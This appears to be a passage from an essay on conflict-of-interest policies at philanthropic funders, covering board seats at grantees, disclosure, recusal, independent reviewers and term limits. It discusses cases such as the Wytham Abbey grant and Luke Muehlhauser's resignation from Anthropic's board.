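Hewlett's president allows a staff member to join a grantee's board only if this would not compromise the foundation's interests. That test does not protect the grantee's independence. Hewlett also forbids staff to use personal influence to win grants for organizations they are connected to, but exempts board seats approved under its separate staff guidelines. The exemption removes a restraint on advocacy from the staff most likely to need it, although a foundation that lets an employee join a grantee's board presumably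 wants to hear the employee's opinion of the grantee.

Mott's policy bars a trustee who sits on a grantee's board from monitoring and evaluating the grant, as well as from taking part in the decision to make it. This prevents the trustee from judging, on the foundation's behalf, a project they helped oversee as a director. Many conflict rules don't cover monitoring and evaluation. Mott has a separate policy for its staff.

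The Wytham Abbey grant shows how much these differences could matter. Under Atlantic's rules, Zabel would have needed an exception to join the charity's board and could not have investigated the grant. The board chair would have had to approve it, and Atlantic would have published the conflict. Under Coefficient's current rules, the lawyers could have chosen anything from telling the other approvers about the conflict to removing Zabel from the investigation. Open Philanthropy's leaders already knew about both her roles, so disclosure alone would probably have changed nothing.

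None of these policies includes figures on exceptions or recusals, so it is hard to judge how well they work. Coefficient could report each year how many grants went to organizations with one of its employees on the board and how many of those grants had an independent reviewer.

### Disclosure and the privacy objection

Disclosure within a funder mainly helps colleagues account for an employee's advocacy for a grantee. If the person approving a grant knows that the employee investigating it sits on the grantee's board, they can ask harder questions or discount some of the employee's enthusiasm. Disclosure does not change the employee's vote on the board, the information they hear there, or the weight that other directors give their opinions.

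Public disclosure would also let outsiders check the funder's judgment. In the discussion of Habryka's draft, a critic wrote that Open Philanthropy's silence made them trust its work significantly less, because they had to assume that any decision might be biased. The critic acknowledged that Open Philanthropy mostly advised a few donors who could see private details, whereas a fund that raises money from the public owes its donors more openness. That defense is weaker now that Coefficient also directs a substantial amount of other donors' money. Rejected applicants and the grantee's other supporters also have an interest in knowing about conflicts, and they cannot ask to see the funder's files.

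The privacy objection is strongest for personal relationships. The Long-Term Future Fund's draft policy would have required it to publicly disclose some past romances between evaluators and grantees, roughly those that lasted more than two weeks or three dates. A grantee who needed the money could hardly refuse the disclosure. Another participant in the discussion preferred recusal partly because it would protect the privacy of both people.

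Funders and their staff can limit what they disclose about a conflict. *COI policies for grantmakers*, a 2023 guide, suggests classifying conflicts as moderate or high, or letting a grantmaker withdraw without explaining why. A funder could publish a similar label and what it did about the conflict, and keep the personal details private.

The privacy objection is weak for board seats because US charities already name their directors in public tax filings. A sentence on the grant page saying that the investigator sits on the grantee's board would reveal almost nothing private. Coefficient could add one without going back to publishing its employees' friendships. Such a sentence would have let readers learn about Zabel's dual role from the grant page instead of by questioning her in an online discussion.

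### Recusal and independent reviewers

Recusal prevents an investigator from arguing for a grantee when the funder decides on a grant, but the investigator can still influence the grantee from its board. Recusal also works less well if colleagues informally ask for the investigator's opinion and then follow it.

Habryka thought funders should use recusal sparingly. On his fund, usually only one or two people knew enough about a project to assess it, and they were also the most likely to have a conflict. The members worked part-time and could not spend more than about an hour together on each grant, so if the expert withdrew, the others would have to reject a promising project or take the expert's word for it. Habryka also worried that strict rules would penalize evaluators for getting to know the people doing the best work. When a member had a conflict, his fund looked for more references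 and outside opinions but usually still gave that member's vote some weight.

Others replied that the recused person could still answer questions while someone else investigated. One argued that the policy achieves nothing if conflicted members still make the decision. Habryka's argument is fairly good for a small part-time committee but weaker for a funder that can pay someone to spend two weeks on a $10 million grant.

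When an evaluator withdraws because of a conflict of interest, the chance that the project still gets an informed review depends heavily on how many other evaluators remain. Suppose each evaluator independently has a 30% chance of knowing a project well enough to judge it. If one evaluator remains, the chance of an informed review is 30%. If five remain, the chance that at least one is well informed is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

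In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process, recommenders direct separate shares of the money, so an applicant needs only one enthusiastic supporter. A recommender with a conflict of interest may answer questions but may not otherwise discuss the applicant or fund it. A participant in an earlier round wrote that this rule harmed applicants less than one might expect, because other recommenders often made up for it. But Jaan Tallinn, one of the funders, chose the recommenders with some input from the others, and the funders decided how much money each recommender would direct. The process therefore did little to limit Tallinn's influence over organizations where he is a director.

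An independent reviewer is a good compromise when the investigator's knowledge is valuable. The investigator can explain what they know, and the reviewer can talk to other people and write a separate recommendation. The reviewer should not report to the investigator. When Nick Beckstead investigated Redwood's first grants, Karnofsky was one of his chief executives.

The reviewer also needs some power. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* describes a group of outside organizations that comment on proposed grants. Early messages to recommenders mistakenly suggested that the panel could veto grants. Its opinions are not binding, so it can point out a conflict that insiders have missed but cannot stop the grant.

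In a comment on the 2023 guide, one reader questioned whether a board seat should lead to recusal, arguing that a funder may want the seat in order to oversee the money. Another replied that a seat taken for that purpose is different from a first-time application by a charity whose director happens to work for the fund. In the case of such an application, the second reader would always disclose the connection and often require recusal. The distinction makes sense for a first grant, but by the time of a renewal, an employee who joined the board on the funder's behalf may be as attached to the charity as someone who was already on it.

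Financial conflicts are easier to remove. When the Long-Term Future Fund closed, its managers planned to distribute up to three quarters of the remaining money mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new grantmaking platform that Habryka had started. To avoid the appearance of a conflict, Habryka's organization, Lightcone, waived fees totaling 5%, though he would still help decide where the money went.

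### Observers, outside nominees and term limits

If staff became board observers, as Coefficient suggests, the funder would lose its vote, including on the choice of executives and new directors. On most other matters the change may be small, because boards seldom have close votes. The observer would still hear news early, and the chief executive would still know who funds the organization. NCFP suggests that an observer could have "full rights of participation," which would let them argue for a plan as forcefully as any director.

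Observers don't owe the grantee a director's duty of loyalty. This makes the role simpler for the funder's employee but not necessarily safer for the grantee, because an observer's job may include pressing the funder's case hard enough that a director doing the same could breach that duty.

An observer who attends only the discussions of the funded project learns less about the organization's other business. This restriction works well when a foundation pays for one program at a large charity. It would exclude the observer from very little at a small research group that gets most of its money from Coefficient, because almost everything on the agenda would concern the funded work.

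Having an employee give feedback without attending board meetings limits the funder's influence more, because the employee has no vote and hears only what the grantee chooses to share. Even so, grantees sometimes change their plans after a casual suggestion from Open Philanthropy's staff, and detailed written comments would probably influence them more. Feedback is safest when the employee makes clear which comments could affect the next grant.

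A funder could instead choose an outside nominee, who has no job at the funder to protect. But the funder would still have a say in who holds a vote on the board. NCFP also expects the nominee to make sure the board hears about the foundation's interests. That expectation can conflict with the duty of loyalty just as an employee's job can, especially if the funder can replace a nominee who disappoints it.

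Term limits prevent relationships between program officers and grantees from lasting indefinitely. The Hewlett Foundation has advertised a program officer position with an eight-year limit, which eventually gives every grantee a new contact who can reconsider old commitments. But eight years is a long time in AI safety, and the same limit on board service would not have affected Karnofsky's four years at OpenAI or Zabel's roughly five at Effective Ventures.

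Limiting how long a person serves on a grantee's board does not reduce the funder's influence if a colleague takes over the seat. To reduce it, the grantee would have to limit the seat itself, for example by ending it after three years unless the other directors vote to renew it. Term limits on program officers' jobs can create a new conflict, since an officer in their final year may hope to work for a grantee. Atlantic and Mott partly deal with past ties by asking people to disclose positions they held during the previous three years.

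### Luke Muehlhauser's resignation from Anthropic's board

Resignation ends a person's vote, access to board papers and future duties as a director all at once. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance and policy, left Anthropic's board in 2024. Anthropic is a company, not a grantee. Dustin Moskovitz invested in it early, but not through Open Philanthropy. The case is still relevant because Muehlhauser owed duties to two organizations with an interest in the same policies.

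Anthropic announced that Muehlhauser was leaving its board "to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy." According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #69*, Muehlhauser said more specifically that the board seat conflicted with his work at Open Philanthropy and its policy advocacy.

Suppose he was considering a grant to a group that wanted a law requiring outside safety tests. The law might delay Anthropic's next model by three months, or hurt a less careful competitor more. Either way, he would be advising a funder on a policy that affected a company he helped govern, and he might know the company's confidential plans. Recusal would have been impractical because so many of his grants could raise the same problem.

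Mowshowitz did not see a conflict. He argued that if Anthropic considered a director's support for strong regulation a problem, something might be very wrong at Anthropic. He suspected there was more to the story, and he thought the board seat was the more important of the two jobs. Another commenter also doubted that the conflict was serious enough to justify leaving. This commenter's impression was that Open Philanthropy funded few groups working directly on legislation and mostly supported policies that Anthropic also favored.

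Mowshowitz is right that supporting regulation need not be disloyal to Anthropic. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public mission and the interests of people it affects. But the conflict over confidential information remains, and outsiders may still suspect that Open Philanthropy's policy grants serve Anthropic, especially if the two favor the same policies. Muehlhauser's stated reason is therefore quite plausible, even if he had others.

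Some people objected more to the loss of the seat than to his personal decision. One commenter thought Open Philanthropy could easily have replaced him with someone who held similar views. An Open Philanthropy employee would have had some of the same problems, though an outside nominee might have avoided most of them. Another commenter had a weak impression that Open Philanthropy had the right to fill the seat, and thought giving it up was a mistake. But control of the seat was due to pass that July to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, so Open Philanthropy would have lost any right to choose his successor within a few months.

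A person who resigns from one position can keep other ties to the same organization. Shortly before Muehlhauser's departure, Karnofsky announced that he was leaving Open Philanthropy's staff for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He said he was no longer much involved in grantmaking and wanted to end confusion about his role in funding decisions, especially because of his marriage to Anthropic's president. His move made it clearer to grantees that he did not decide on their applications. But he planned to stay on Open Philanthropy's board, where he could still help oversee the people who made those decisions.
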